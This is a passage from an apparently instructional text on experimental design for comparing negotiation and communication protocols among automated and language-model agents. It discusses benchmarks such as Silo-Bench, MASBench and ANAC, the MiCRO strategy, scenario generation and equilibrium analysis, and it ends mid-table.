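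Reusing one workflow is harder when the protocols divide the work differently. *Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) describes three versions of one application, built on MCP, A2A and a mixture of the two, with a common set of 30 queries. The MCP version calls its tools within a single context window, while the A2A version delegates to other agents. Any difference between their results would therefore combine the effects of the protocol and of using several agents.

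### Silo-Bench: varying several factors at once

Keeping the model fixed makes a comparison cleaner, but the result then applies only to that model. A *factorial* design deals with this by testing every combination of the factors. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined six team sizes, from 2 to 100 agents, with three communication methods and three models, and ran each of the 54 combinations on 30 tasks, for 1,620 runs in total.

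Each agent held part of the data, and the team had to compute an answer from all of it, such as the largest number in a long list. The agents could message individuals, broadcast to everyone or write to shared files. Their prompts followed one template, in which only the descriptions of the communication method, its available actions, the task and each agent's own data varied. This table gives the average percentage of agents that submitted the right answer.

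| Model | Individual messages | Broadcast | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9 | 40.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 10.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

A team that tested only DeepSeek might have recommended broadcasting, which was the worst method for Qwen. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Averaging the three models would put individual messages first, at 23%, and hide that DeepSeek did slightly better with broadcasts.

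The type of task mattered too. With DeepSeek, broadcasting led by about seven points on tasks where one agent could collect everyone's results. Individual messages led by about five points on tasks where each agent mainly needed data from its neighbours.

Liu and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so DeepSeek's 1.5-point advantage with broadcasting could easily be chance. GPT-OSS scored six points higher with individual messages, but it also generated 580 tokens per round with them, compared with 149 with broadcasts, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

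### Structured and free-form negotiation

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the rules of bargaining directly. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second valued A at 1 and B at 2. The best agreement gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a joint value of 400. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, so agents that never look for a trade can still reach 75% efficiency.

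The agents negotiated in one of three ways: in free-form text, with a fixed set of message types and turns, or with the same structure plus a program that checked each message and returned invalid ones. The researchers ran 30 trials of each with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout.

With Scout, average efficiency among completed agreements rose from 76% in free-form text to 84% with structure, and checking made little difference (83%). With the 8B model, the corresponding figures were 75%, 76% and 78%. Structure helped Scout find better trades, while the 8B model's agreements stayed close to an even split. Checking reduced the variation between the 8B model's agreements by almost half.

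Measured success rates were also higher with the structured protocol, but changing the protocol had changed how the researchers measured success. Both models reached agreement in every structured trial, against 90% of free-form trials for the 8B model and 93% for Scout. The researchers could read structured messages reliably, but relied on a program that searched free-form text for particular words and patterns. When they read the 8B model's three failed conversations, two contained agreements that the program had missed, which puts the model's true free-form rate at about 97%.

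This correction also affects efficiency. If failed trials count as zero, the 8B model's free-form average is 68%, eight points below the structured average. If the two missed agreements were of typical quality, the free-form average rises to about 73% and the gap shrinks to three points.

In another task, three agents had to divide five jobs. Albayaydh and Zhao found that their code sent the same instructions in all three conditions, so the planned comparison would have tested one protocol against itself. They used up their quota after 24 trials, only one of which succeeded. A team can catch duplicated instructions by printing and comparing the full prompts for each condition before the first trial.

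*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports the opposite effect of structure. In its supply-chain negotiations, agents restricted to structured messages reached agreement less often than agents that bargained in words, and their deals were less efficient. The structured agents still agreed 96.4% of the time and reached 92.8% efficiency. Most of the fall in agreement came from models below the flagship tier. The two studies used different tasks and models, so both results may be right, but together they show that structure does not always help.

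### A scheduling protocol and the advice that came with it

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains from structure. In each of 200 problems, five agents with private calendars had to find a 20-minute meeting slot that suited everyone. In the basic condition, they only talked. In the memory condition, each agent also had a list of its own free periods, and the team kept a record of proposed and rejected slots.

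The third condition added a protocol with three phases. Agents first name the broad blocks in which they have the most free time, such as the afternoon of day 2. They then propose exact slots within the most popular blocks. Finally, they vote 1 or 0 on every proposed slot, and a slot wins only if it gets all five votes. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Basic | Memory | Memory and protocol |
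|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1 | 2 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 38 | 63 |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5 | 40 | 63.5 |

The last two columns isolate the protocol best. Qwen-Plus improved by 50 points between the basic and final conditions, but memory accounts for 26.5 of them and the protocol for 23.5. There was no condition with the protocol alone, so the results don't show how well it would work without memory.

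One of the recorded problems shows how the voting helped. Without the protocol, four agents accepted a slot at 8:00 on day 4, while the fifth only repeated the time. The slot suited everyone, but the leader kept waiting for votes until the rounds ran out. With the protocol, all five agents voted 1 and the meeting went ahead.

Some of the improvement may have come from advice in the protocol's prompts, which include instructions to propose times that nobody else has suggested, a formula for checking whether a slot fits, and a list of common mistakes to avoid. The memory prompts also cover how to check a slot, but in less detail. To separate the effect of the advice from that of the protocol's rules, an experimenter could add a fourth condition in which agents receive the same advice but negotiate in free-form text.

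Chu and colleagues also compared their scheduling system with versions built on CAMEL and AgentVerse, two general frameworks for teams of agents. On a sample of 60 problems with Qwen-Plus, the versions built on these frameworks solved 22% and 23%, while the system with memory and the protocol solved 58%. The researchers note that the systems also differed in how they prepared calendars, stored conversations and constructed messages. The comparison can help someone choose a complete system, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from the protocol.

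The protocol also made agents reveal more. In free-form negotiation, agents were prompted to share only their decisions about particular slots. Under the protocol, they announced their freest blocks and then disclosed their availability for every candidate slot (15 in the recorded example).

### When protocols use different information

In the earlier five-contract example, a mediator that can see both agents' utilities would add up each row and pick B, with a sum of 1.3. Two agents that use the MiCRO strategy and know only their own utilities reach C, with a sum of 1.2, if the buyer makes the first offer. The mediator scores higher, but it solves an easier problem because it only has to find the largest of five sums.

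Outside an experiment, someone has to supply that list, and the agents may have reasons to lie. If the buyer reports a utility of 0 for everything except A, the mediator calculates a sum of 1.1 for A and at most 0.9 for any other contract, so it picks A and the buyer gets 0.9 instead of 0.7. An experiment that gives the mediator the true utilities doesn't test how the protocol handles false reports.

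Some mediators need less information. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes one that asks the agents a series of questions as it searches for a good contract. The paper contrasts this with a combinatorial auction, in which bidders can bid on packages of items. The organiser of such an auction collects all the private utilities at the start and calculates the allocation in one step.

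*Who Should Know What?* (2026) shows that the information available can change which protocol does better. In 30 simulated markets, two agents either negotiated a trade directly, in up to eight turns, or voted on a trade proposed by a mediator. The mediator did best with complete information about the agents' values, coming close to the highest possible joint gain. With little or only coarse information, direct negotiation did better because the agents could learn from each other's proposals. Testing at only one extreme would have shown a clear winner and missed this reversal.

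Even this experiment did not completely isolate the effect of information, because the negotiators pursued their own gains while the mediator had a different objective and prompt. The researchers therefore recommend treating the results as a comparison of whole designs.

A fair comparison can treat information as an experimental condition, as this study does. The experimenter runs each protocol with agents that know only their own preferences, with agents that have partial information about the other side, and with agents that have full information, then reports the results separately. Some combinations are impossible, such as a mediator that calculates the best contract without knowing any utilities, and the report should leave those cells of the results table empty.

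A fully informed solver is still useful as a reference point. Liu and colleagues gave a single agent all the data their teams had to share. On the hardest tasks, with the amount of data meant for two agents, the single agent succeeded 80% of the time and the two-agent team 41%. The team's shortfall therefore came largely from having to coordinate. The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain, because this comparison implies an average success rate of 62% for two-agent GPT-OSS teams across all tasks, while the paper's main results give 34%.

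The other approach is to treat disclosure as a drawback of the protocol and report what each agent discloses and to whom. In the five-contract example, the fully informed mediator needs ten utilities. The voting mediator, starting from E, reaches B after eight yes-or-no answers. The MiCRO agents exchange four offers and an acceptance, but they disclose these to each other, and an opponent can exploit information that a neutral mediator would keep private. The report should list these disclosures separately instead of adding them into one score, because they go to different recipients and a vote reveals less than an exact utility.

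## Choosing and describing the test problems

Suppose protocol P beats protocol Q by 0.1 when the issues are independent and loses by 0.1 when the issues affect one another. On a test set with 15 independent-issue problems and 5 interdependent ones, P leads by an average of 0.05. With 5 independent-issue problems and 15 interdependent ones, Q leads by 0.05, even though the protocols, agents and time limit are the same. Experimenters therefore have to choose the mix of problems deliberately and describe it well enough for readers to judge whether their own problems are similar.

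### Agents, domain size and conflict

The number of agents matters because each can usually veto a deal. If each agent would accept a fifth of the contracts, and their preferences are unrelated, two agents will both accept about 4% of the contracts, while five will all accept only about 0.03%. In a domain of 10,000 contracts, that leaves about 400 possible agreements for two agents and about three for five. A protocol that finds agreements by trial and error could easily do well with two agents and fail with five.

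Domain size matters most when agents work through contracts one at a time. A small program can make thousands of offers in three minutes, but a language model that takes five seconds per offer can make at most 36. This weakness wouldn't show in a domain with only a few dozen contracts, because the model could offer most of them in time.

Experimenters can also control how much the agents' preferences conflict. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) uses a compatibility ratio, M/C, where M is the highest total reward the agents can reach together and C is the sum of what each could get if only its own preferences counted. In the earlier five-contract example, M is 1.3 and C is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the ratio is 0.72. At a ratio of 1, both agents can get their best result at once. The paper generates scenarios with ratios of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so experimenters can see whether a method fails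 only when the conflict is severe.

### Independent and interdependent issues

With additive utility, an agent can find its best contract by choosing the best value for each issue separately. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* notes that such utilities are often too simple for real domains.

Marsa-Maestre and colleagues represent interdependent preferences as a set of boxes in the space of contracts. Each box covers a range of values and carries a weight. A contract's utility is the total weight of the boxes that contain it. This table gives three boxes from their paper, for an agent negotiating over three issues with values from 1 to 20.

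| Weight | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 4 | any | any |
| 12 | any | 3 to 6 | 12 to 17 |
| 7 | 1 to 5 | 7 to 10 | 10 to 12 |

The contract (3, 4, 14) lies in the boxes with weights 10 and 12, so its utility is 22, the highest possible. The contract (3, 8, 11) lies in the boxes with weights 10 and 7, for a utility of 17. (The paper's own worked example gives a utility of 19 to the contract (5, 4, 11), which actually lies in none of the boxes.)

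Suppose the agent starts from (3, 8, 11) and changes one issue at a time, keeping only improvements. Changing issue 2 to 4 takes the contract out of the box worth 7, but doesn't bring it into the box worth 12, because issue 3 is still too low. Changing issue 3 to 14 also loses the 7 and gains nothing. No single change helps, so the agent stops at 17. Such a contract is a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change improves it but a better contract exists elsewhere. The agent could escape by first moving issue 3 to 12, which gains nothing, and then moving issue 2.

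A mediator that changes one issue at a time and keeps a change only if every party gains can get stuck in the same way. An experimenter who tests it only on additive problems will never see this happen.

A description of the test problems should also include a measure of how hard the interdependence makes the search, because the label "interdependent" isn't enough. In *Balancing Utility and Deal Probability for Auction-Based Negotiations*, Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues studied two ways of choosing bids that had worked well in auctions with interdependent issues. Both did drastically worse when the utilities were highly nonlinear.

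### Building a scenario from its frontier

Researchers usually write the agents' utility functions and then estimate the Pareto frontier with a search program, such as a genetic algorithm. In a large domain with many local optima, the program may miss the best contracts. The estimated frontier is then too low, and mediocre agreements look nearly optimal. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues avoid this problem with a generator that starts from the Pareto frontier and then creates utility functions to match it. They built it for their "negotiation handbook", a planned guide to which protocol suits which problem.

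**Choose the frontier.** For two agents with utilities u₁ and u₂, the basic frontier is the curve

u₁^(2α₁) + u₂^(2α₂) = 1

The user sets its shape through α₁ and α₂. If both are 0.5, the curve is a straight line, and whatever one agent gains the other loses. If both are 1, the curve bulges outward: an even split gives each agent about 0.71, for a sum of 1.41, while giving everything to one agent yields a sum of only 1. If both are 0.25, an even split gives each agent just 0.25, so the fairest deal on the frontier has the lowest sum. Unequal values make the frontier lopsided, and users can combine several curves for more complicated shapes. (The paper links competitive scenarios with "concave" frontiers in one passage and "convex" ones in another, so it is safer to report the values of α.)

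**Fill in the utility histogram.** An ordinary plot of the agents' utilities shows one dot for each pair of values, whether one contract or a thousand would produce it. The histogram adds the number of contracts at each point. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues give an example with two issues that each take ten values, for 100 contracts in total:

| Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Number of contracts |
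|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 29 |
| 0 | 0 | 37 |

The top two rows are the frontier, so 34% of the contracts are efficient. For larger scenarios, the user chooses a probability distribution that places most contracts near the frontier, places most far below it, or spreads them evenly between the two. Two scenarios with the same frontier can differ greatly in how easily the agents come across a good contract.

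**The generator builds utility functions that reproduce the histogram.** It reserves a separate region of the domain for each group of contracts. In this example, it could use a 10-by-10 grid and reserve a 4-by-4 block for the 16 contracts in the top row of the table. Agent 1's utility function gives that block a weight of 1, and agent 2's gives it 0.6. A 3-by-6 block can hold the next 18 contracts. The group of 29 needs several blocks, because no rectangle on the grid has 29 cells. The remaining cells are worth 0 to both agents.

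Because the blocks don't overlap, the finished functions give exactly the utilities in the histogram. The experimenter therefore knows the true frontier without searching for it and can measure how far any agreement falls short. The generator can also use bell-shaped regions instead of flat blocks. These add some unplanned contracts with lower utilities, but the frontier keeps its shape as long as the regions don't overlap.

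The user can also make the search harder without changing the histogram. If the generator scatters the 16 best contracts for agent 1 as single cells, instead of putting them in one block, the utilities of nearby contracts are a much weaker guide to where the best ones are. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues demonstrate this with two scenarios that have identical histograms. Contracts tend to have similar utilities up to about 5.9 steps apart in one scenario, but only up to 1.7 steps apart in the other. An experimenter can use such a pair to test whether a protocol's problem lies in searching or in reconciling the agents' interests.

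The method only works if someone can write down the whole utility function in advance. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues give the example of agents negotiating over the positions of pieces on a chessboard. There are far too many positions to value one by one, so the scenario would have to include a program that calculates utilities when an agent needs them. The experimenter would again have to estimate the frontier.

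### Describing a scenario in numbers

The handbook also defines measures that experimenters can calculate for scenarios from any source. Four of them cover most of what a reader needs to know about how difficult a scenario is.

**Ruggedness** is how bumpy an agent's utility function is. One way to measure it is *fitness-distance correlation*, the correlation between a contract's utility and its distance from the agent's best contract. Suppose one issue has five values, with utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in that order. Utility falls steadily with distance from the best value, so the correlation is −1 and the search is easy. If the order is 1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, the correlation is only −0.3, and an agent that moves one step at a time can get stuck at 0.8 or 0.6.

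**Epistasis** measures how strongly issues interact by comparing how much two issues together reveal about an agent's utility with how much each reveals alone. Suppose a stereo is worth 1 if its tuner and speakers are the same brand and 0 otherwise, and each part is equally likely to be either of two brands. The tuner's brand alone reveals nothing about the stereo's utility, but the two brands together determine it.

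This measure needs care because two issues can provide more information about utility together than the sum of what each provides alone, even when they don't interact. Suppose utility is additive and two yes-or-no issues are each worth 0.5. Each issue alone provides 0.5 bits of information about the total, while the pair provides 1.5 bits. An experimenter should therefore calculate epistasis for an additive scenario of the same size as a baseline.

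A scenario is more **competitive** when the contracts with the highest social welfare treat the agents more unequally. On the frontier with both values of α at 0.25, deals that give one agent everything have the highest sums, while with both values at 1, an even split has the highest sum.

The **share of acceptable agreements** is the fraction of contracts that give every agent more than its reservation value. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which studies five-party negotiations between language models, reports a related count for each of its 20 main scenarios, in which 8 to 10 packages meet the thresholds of all four honest parties. Readers also need the total number of packages to turn this count into a share, because ten acceptable packages are much easier to find among 50 than among a million.

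These numbers can mislead if a utility function is smooth in one region and rugged in another, because a single average describes neither region accurately. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues suggest calculating the measures separately for each region. In very large domains, experimenters can calculate some measures only from a sample of contracts, which may miss rare excellent ones. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues call their set of measures preliminary because they did not yet know which properties affect protocols most.

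### How a very simple strategy did well in ANAC's domains

The scenarios from the first years of ANAC, the yearly negotiation competition, became the default test for two-party strategies. Many entrants used *opponent modelling*, inferring the other agent's preferences or plans from its offers. In *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, De Jonge (2022) tested whether the scenarios rewarded opponent modelling. He wrote MiCRO, the strategy from the earlier five-contract example, which does not model its opponent. MiCRO concedes one contract at a time, and only when its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random. It never offers or accepts a contract worth less than its reservation value.

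MiCRO treats any new offer from its opponent as a concession, even one that is worse for MiCRO than the last, because the opponent may still have given something up. It needs only a ranking of the contracts and the point in that ranking where they become worse than no deal.

De Jonge ran MiCRO against the top three agents of ANAC 2018 on the 18 two-party domains of ANAC 2013, with the usual three-minute limit. He repeated every pairing on every domain at least three times. The table shows each agent's average utility.

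| Agent | All opponents, including itself | The other three agents | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.667 | 0.641 | 0.745 |
| Beta One | 0.654 | 0.636 | 0.708 |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.598 | 0.607 | 0.57 |
| Meng Wan | 0.57 | 0.585 | 0.54 |

MiCRO led Beta One by 0.013, but by only 0.005 when negotiations between copies of the same agent were excluded. When the two met directly, Beta One scored 0.686 and MiCRO 0.685. MiCRO therefore matched the best agents that model their opponents, without doing any opponent modelling itself. This is enough to cast doubt on the test, even though the margins are too small to show that MiCRO is a much better negotiator.

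The 2018 agents were written for negotiations between three parties, so the comparison may have put them at a disadvantage. De Jonge therefore also tested MiCRO against leading agents from 2012 and 2013, when the competition used two-party problems of this kind. MiCRO averaged 0.689 against 0.66 for the next agent in the 2012 test, and 0.68 against 0.65 in the 2013 test. Without self-play, it tied for first in the 2012 test and led by about 0.02 in the 2013 test. It also tied for first with AgentGG against the 2019 agents, but that test used only the 12 smallest domains because one agent crashed whenever there were more than 1,000 possible offers.

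MiCRO has not won every contest. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that it finished ninth of 19 in ANAC 2022 and second of 15 in 2023, although an equilibrium analysis later ranked it first for 2022.

### Why the domains suited MiCRO

When two MiCRO agents negotiate, each works down its own list of contracts at the same pace until their acceptable contracts overlap. The agreement they reach depends on how many contracts each agent ranks above it. De Jonge proved that if an efficient contract is equally far down both lists, its utilities are the lowest that two MiCRO agents will settle for. He calls these utilities the agents' *balance values*.

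De Jonge then compared the balance values with the *Nash bargaining solution*, the contract with the highest Nash product, in the 35 domains of ANAC 2012 and 2013. The balance values were within 0.1 of the solution's utilities for both agents in 29 domains, and within 0.05 in 20. Simply counting offers therefore led MiCRO close to a standard definition of the ideal compromise. He saw no obvious reason why so many domains should have this symmetry.

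Adding three contracts, worth 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 to the buyer and 0.15 each to the supplier, upsets the symmetry in the five-contract example. Both agents prefer contract A, which is worth 0.9 to the buyer and 0.2 to the supplier, to all three, so a sensible pair would never sign them. But the new contracts push B from second to fifth place on the buyer's list. If the supplier opens, it offers D, C, B and E while the buyer offers A and the three new contracts. The supplier's best remaining proposal is then A, which the buyer accepts. The added contracts therefore reduce the supplier's utility from 0.6 to 0.2. A supplier that had worked out the buyer's preferences might have noticed that the buyer was conceding very little and held out for B.

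De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential and recommends testing new strategies on harder problems, such as the board game Diplomacy or the large, nonlinear domains of ANAC 2014. Researchers who keep using the older domains should at least include MiCRO in the comparison.

### MiCRO with more than two parties

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to negotiations with several opponents. Their version makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many new offers as it has. If it instead matched the opponent that had made the most, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third agent waited to benefit.

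This rule created a deadlock. Suppose the first agent repeats an old offer, the second accepts it, and the third rejects it and repeats an offer of its own. Nobody has made a new offer, so nobody concedes, and the same thing can happen in every round. The researchers solved this by counting the first acceptance of an offer as if the accepting agent had proposed it.

They tested MiCRO on ten three-party scenarios from ANAC 2015 against the winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018. On a scale from 0 to 100, MiCRO averaged 81.40, ahead of AgreeableAgent2018 (80.46), PonPoko (79.59) and Atlas3 (75.84). Its lead of 0.94 over AgreeableAgent2018 is only about twice the standard error, and they say it may not be statistically significant. MiCRO reached agreement less often than AgreeableAgent2018 (in 93% of its negotiations, compared with 98%) but got more from the agreements it made. The three-party scenarios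 thus seem to have the same weakness as the two-party ones.

If a trivial strategy such as MiCRO can win on a test set, the results cannot show which sophisticated strategy is best. Strategies may still get different scores, but the differences need not come from the skills the test set was meant to measure. A test set on which MiCRO loses is not necessarily good either, since MiCRO might lose for reasons unrelated to opponent modelling.

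Protocol comparisons need a similar check, and picking a contract at random is a useful baseline. In the five-contract example, a random choice gives an average sum of 1.12, which is 86% of the maximum of 1.3. A protocol that always reaches C scores 92%, which is high but only six points above random choice. Experimenters can run this check on every scenario before they run any agents.

### Generated, hand-written and real problems

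Hand-written scenarios can keep the predictable preferences that random generation removes, such as a buyer's wish for a low price. But people can write only a limited number of scenarios, and they may repeat a feature without noticing, as the symmetry of the ANAC domains shows.

A generator can produce hundreds of scenarios with known properties, but a mistake in the generator affects all of them. *Mind or Message?* (2026) lists checks that its generated scenarios must pass. For example, there must be at least one deal that both sides would accept, the contract with the highest joint value must lie on the frontier, and the two sides must have different top priorities. The checks run on 200 newly generated scenarios, and any failure stops the study before it calls an agent.

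*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* adds another filter, keeping only scenarios that each of its language models can solve alone, in one attempt, with full information. If two of these models then fail to reach a good agreement, the cause is more likely to be their interaction than a lack of reasoning ability. But the filter removes the hardest problems, so the results apply only to problems that a single model can already solve.

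*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses both generated problems and problems taken from documents. In its games, pairs of players take turns agreeing on actions, and nobody can withdraw a commitment. Payoffs come only at the end and depend on which goals the players' combined actions achieved. Players earn partial credit for some goals, while others count only when complete.

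The generator controls seven properties, including the number of players, how far their interests align and whether most goals help or hurt them. It can also add "poison pills". In the paper's example, a player receives an offer that combines a goal worth 30 to it with another worth −25. A short-sighted player accepts because the bundle is worth 5, but a more careful one refuses because the other player also wants the first goal and will probably agree to it later without the second.

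Benac and colleagues compared three ways of judging an offer. A player using the *immediate* method considers only the payoff if the game ended now. A player using the *optimistic* method assumes it will achieve everything it wants anyway, so it looks for harm in an offer. A player using the *pessimistic* method assumes others will bring about some outcomes that hurt it, so it tolerates those and concentrates on gains. The table shows how much each method added to the players' total payoff compared with no negotiation. The generated games are the larger ones in which the players' interests often conflict.

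| Type of game | Immediate | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated: balanced goals | 14.45 | −14.48 | −34.09 |
| Generated: mostly harmful goals | 5.69 | 12.39 | −185.82 |
| Generated: mostly harmful, with poison pills | −12.81 | 11.55 | −196.56 |
| Generated: mostly beneficial goals | 46.85 | −260.52 | 53.72 |
| From climate documents | 18.90 | −82.67 | 26.61 |

Each method came first in at least one type of game, but when the generator made the players' interests more similar, the immediate method led in every type except the one with poison pills. A researcher who had tested only games with mostly beneficial goals would have recommended the pessimistic method, which did very badly when most goals were harmful.

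Benac and colleagues used the same negotiation rules throughout, so these results are about ways of judging offers, not protocols. But they defined the games separately from the rules, so another team could use the same games to compare protocols. They could calculate the best possible play only for small games, in which each player had one or two available actions, so for the larger games they could measure only the improvement over no negotiation.

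The climate games resemble real negotiations in size, with 22 players, 45 goals and about 200 rounds, but the "real negotiation data" behind them are position papers from an exercise in which participants played countries. A language model, GPT-5.2, extracted the goals, the possible actions and how much each player cared about each goal. When Benac and colleagues ran the extraction five times on the same papers, the average similarity was 0.791 for the goals and 0.960 for the actions, where 1 would mean identical wording. Each game therefore depends partly on the extraction as well as on the documents.

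The ranking in the climate games is also uncertain. The results come from five games, and the standard errors for the two leading methods, 9.82 and 7.57, are about as large as the gap between the methods. The five games may also be versions of a single negotiation, since the paper leaves unclear whether they are the five extractions from one set of papers.

Generated problems are best for finding out when a protocol works, because the experimenter can change one property at a time. Problems from documents or practitioners can then show whether the same pattern appears in less tidy cases. Experimenters should report the two sets separately, since a few real cases would barely affect an average that includes hundreds of generated ones.

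### A sampling plan

A team that wants to compare protocols for supply contracts could begin by choosing two levels for each main property:

| Property | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 2 | 4 |
| Number of contracts | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Interaction between issues | None | Strong |
| Conflict between preferences | Mild | Severe |

There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, so ten scenarios for each give the team 160 problems. Before running any agents, the team calculates the descriptors for every scenario, checks that at least one acceptable agreement exists, and measures how well a random choice would do. It also records how many scenarios it rejected and why, because filtering can unintentionally make the set easier.

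The team then uses six scenarios of each type, 96 in total, to fix errors and adjust settings. It holds back the other 64 until the protocols and agents are final. Ideally, someone who isn't working on any of the protocols generates and keeps those 64 scenarios. Running five protocols once on each held-back scenario takes 320 negotiations, or 16 hours at three minutes each.

The held-back problems still belong to types that the team has seen. To test whether a protocol also works on unfamiliar problems, the team can hold back an entire type, such as negotiations with three agents or with moderate interaction between issues. It can add a few hand-written or real contracts as a third set. If it uses old competition scenarios for this third set, it should check that no designer tuned an agent on them.

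The team should publish the results for each of the 16 types as well as the overall average, so that readers can weight them to match their own mix. Suppose protocol P leads protocol Q by 0.1 on independent issues and trails it by 0.1 on interdependent ones. If 30% of a company's contracts involve interdependent issues, the company can work out that P would lead by 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.04 on average. It could also use Q for those contracts and P for the rest.

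## Choosing the agents that will use the protocol

In the 2022 edition of ANAC, 19 agents made alternating offers over randomly generated two-party scenarios, with 60 seconds for each negotiation. Renting (2025) reran the tournament in *Learning in automated negotiation* and added negotiations between copies of the same agent. Two copies of MiCRO, which concedes only in reply to new offers, averaged 0.820 each, while two copies of an entrant called SmartAgent averaged 0.219. The same protocol therefore produced an average social welfare of 1.64 with MiCRO and 0.44 with SmartAgent.

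A gap that large could easily hide a difference between protocols. To deal with this, experimenters can use the same strategies under every protocol, tune strategies separately for each protocol, or look for strategies under each protocol that no agent would gain by abandoning.

### The same strategies under every protocol

Aydoğan and colleagues gave every agent a Conceder strategy under both SAOP and AMOP. Because the agents stay the same, an experimenter can attribute a difference in results to the rules, at least for agents of that kind. This design also suits a team that already has its agents and only needs to choose the rules.

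But people usually write a strategy for a particular protocol. Suppose an experimenter uses MiCRO to compare alternating offers with single-text mediation on the earlier five-contract example. Under alternating offers, two MiCRO agents reach C or B, for a sum of 1.2 or 1.3, depending on who opens. Under mediation, MiCRO receives no offers to answer, so it never concedes. The buyer votes only for A and the supplier only for D. If the first draft is E, no vote replaces it, and the sum is 0.8.

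The mediated protocol's low score comes from a mismatch between the strategy and the rules, which makes alternating offers seem to win easily. In the earlier example, agents that voted for every improvement got from E to B, for a sum of 1.3. The experimenter could rewrite MiCRO to treat the mediator's drafts as offers, but then the two protocols would no longer have the same strategy. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues had to change how MiCRO counts concessions just to move it from two parties to three, still with alternating offers.

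A partial remedy is to include strategies written for each protocol and to run every strategy under each protocol whose rules allow it. If a protocol wins only with the strategies written for it, readers should know that.

### Strategies tuned for each protocol

Tuning the agents for each protocol shows what the protocol can achieve once its users have adapted to it. An experimenter might try 20 concession speeds under each protocol on the development scenarios, keep the best speed for each, and then compare the protocols on the held-back scenarios. A company that will write all the agents itself should probably prefer this design, because it would do the same tuning before using the system.

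Researchers know their own protocol best and have the most reason to improve its agents, so a protocol can win simply because more work went into its agents. At a minimum, each protocol's agents should get the same number of tuning trials.

The experimenter also has to decide what to tune for. Tuning both agents to raise the sum of their utilities makes sense for trains that belong to one railway. But a buyer and a supplier who write their own agents will each tune for their own utility, and the best setting for one agent depends on how the other is tuned. For example, an agent that holds out does well against an opponent that concedes early, but may get no deal against one that also holds out.

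### Strategies in equilibrium

When agents belong to different owners, any owner can replace its agent with a better one. An *empirical equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, among those tested, from which no agent would gain by switching alone. The experimenter finds the equilibria under each protocol and compares the protocols at those equilibria, because owners are unlikely to stay with any other combination.

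This can matter a lot. In the five-contract example with the fully informed mediator, the buyer could gain by reporting a utility of 0 for everything except A. Suppose the supplier can do the same with D, and the mediator breaks ties by tossing a coin. Each cell gives the buyer's true utility, then the supplier's.

| | Supplier reports honestly | Supplier reports only D |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports honestly | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.9 |
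| Buyer reports only A | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.55 |

Each agent does better by misreporting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to misreport, which lowers the expected sum from 1.3 to 1.15.

For alternating offers, suppose each agent can either use MiCRO or open with its favourite contract and then accept anything above its reservation value. Both using MiCRO is an equilibrium. When the buyer opens, for example, switching strategies alone would cut the buyer's payoff from 0.5 to 0.3, or the supplier's from 0.7 to 0.2. The equilibrium payoffs sum to 1.2 if the buyer opens and 1.3 if the supplier does. The mediator therefore does at least as well as alternating offers with honest agents, but worse in equilibrium.

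Equilibrium strategies are the best choice for comparing protocols when the agents have competing owners, but they also take the most work, since the experimenter must find out how every strategy performs against every other.

### Self-play, cross-play and round-robin tournaments

An agent negotiates with copies of itself in *self-play* and with different agents in *cross-play*. A *round-robin tournament* pairs every agent with every other, and may also include self-play.

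Self-play alone is a weak test because an agent's copies share its habits. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that agents trained with the same algorithm can settle on different conventions in different runs. Two agents in one run might learn that a repeated offer means "I am about to walk away", while two in another run might learn that it means "I need more time". Both pairs could do very well in self-play, but agents from different pairs might fail to reach a deal with each other.

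Self-play can also make an agent look worse than it does against a different agent. SmartAgent averaged 0.219 against a copy of itself but 0.994 against an entrant called AgentFish, which got 0.438.

Researchers usually rank the agents in a round robin by their average over all opponents, so the ranking depends on which agents entered. The next table uses Renting's results for MiCRO and the four agents with the highest averages in the rerun. Each row shows one agent's average utility against the agent named at the top of each column. The last two columns exclude self-play.

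| Agent | Charging-Boul | Lucky-Agent2022 | DreamTeam-109Agent | Super-Agent | MiCRO | Average, these four opponents | Average, all 18 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.809 | 0.674 | 0.705 | 0.684 | 0.764 | 0.707 | 0.739 |
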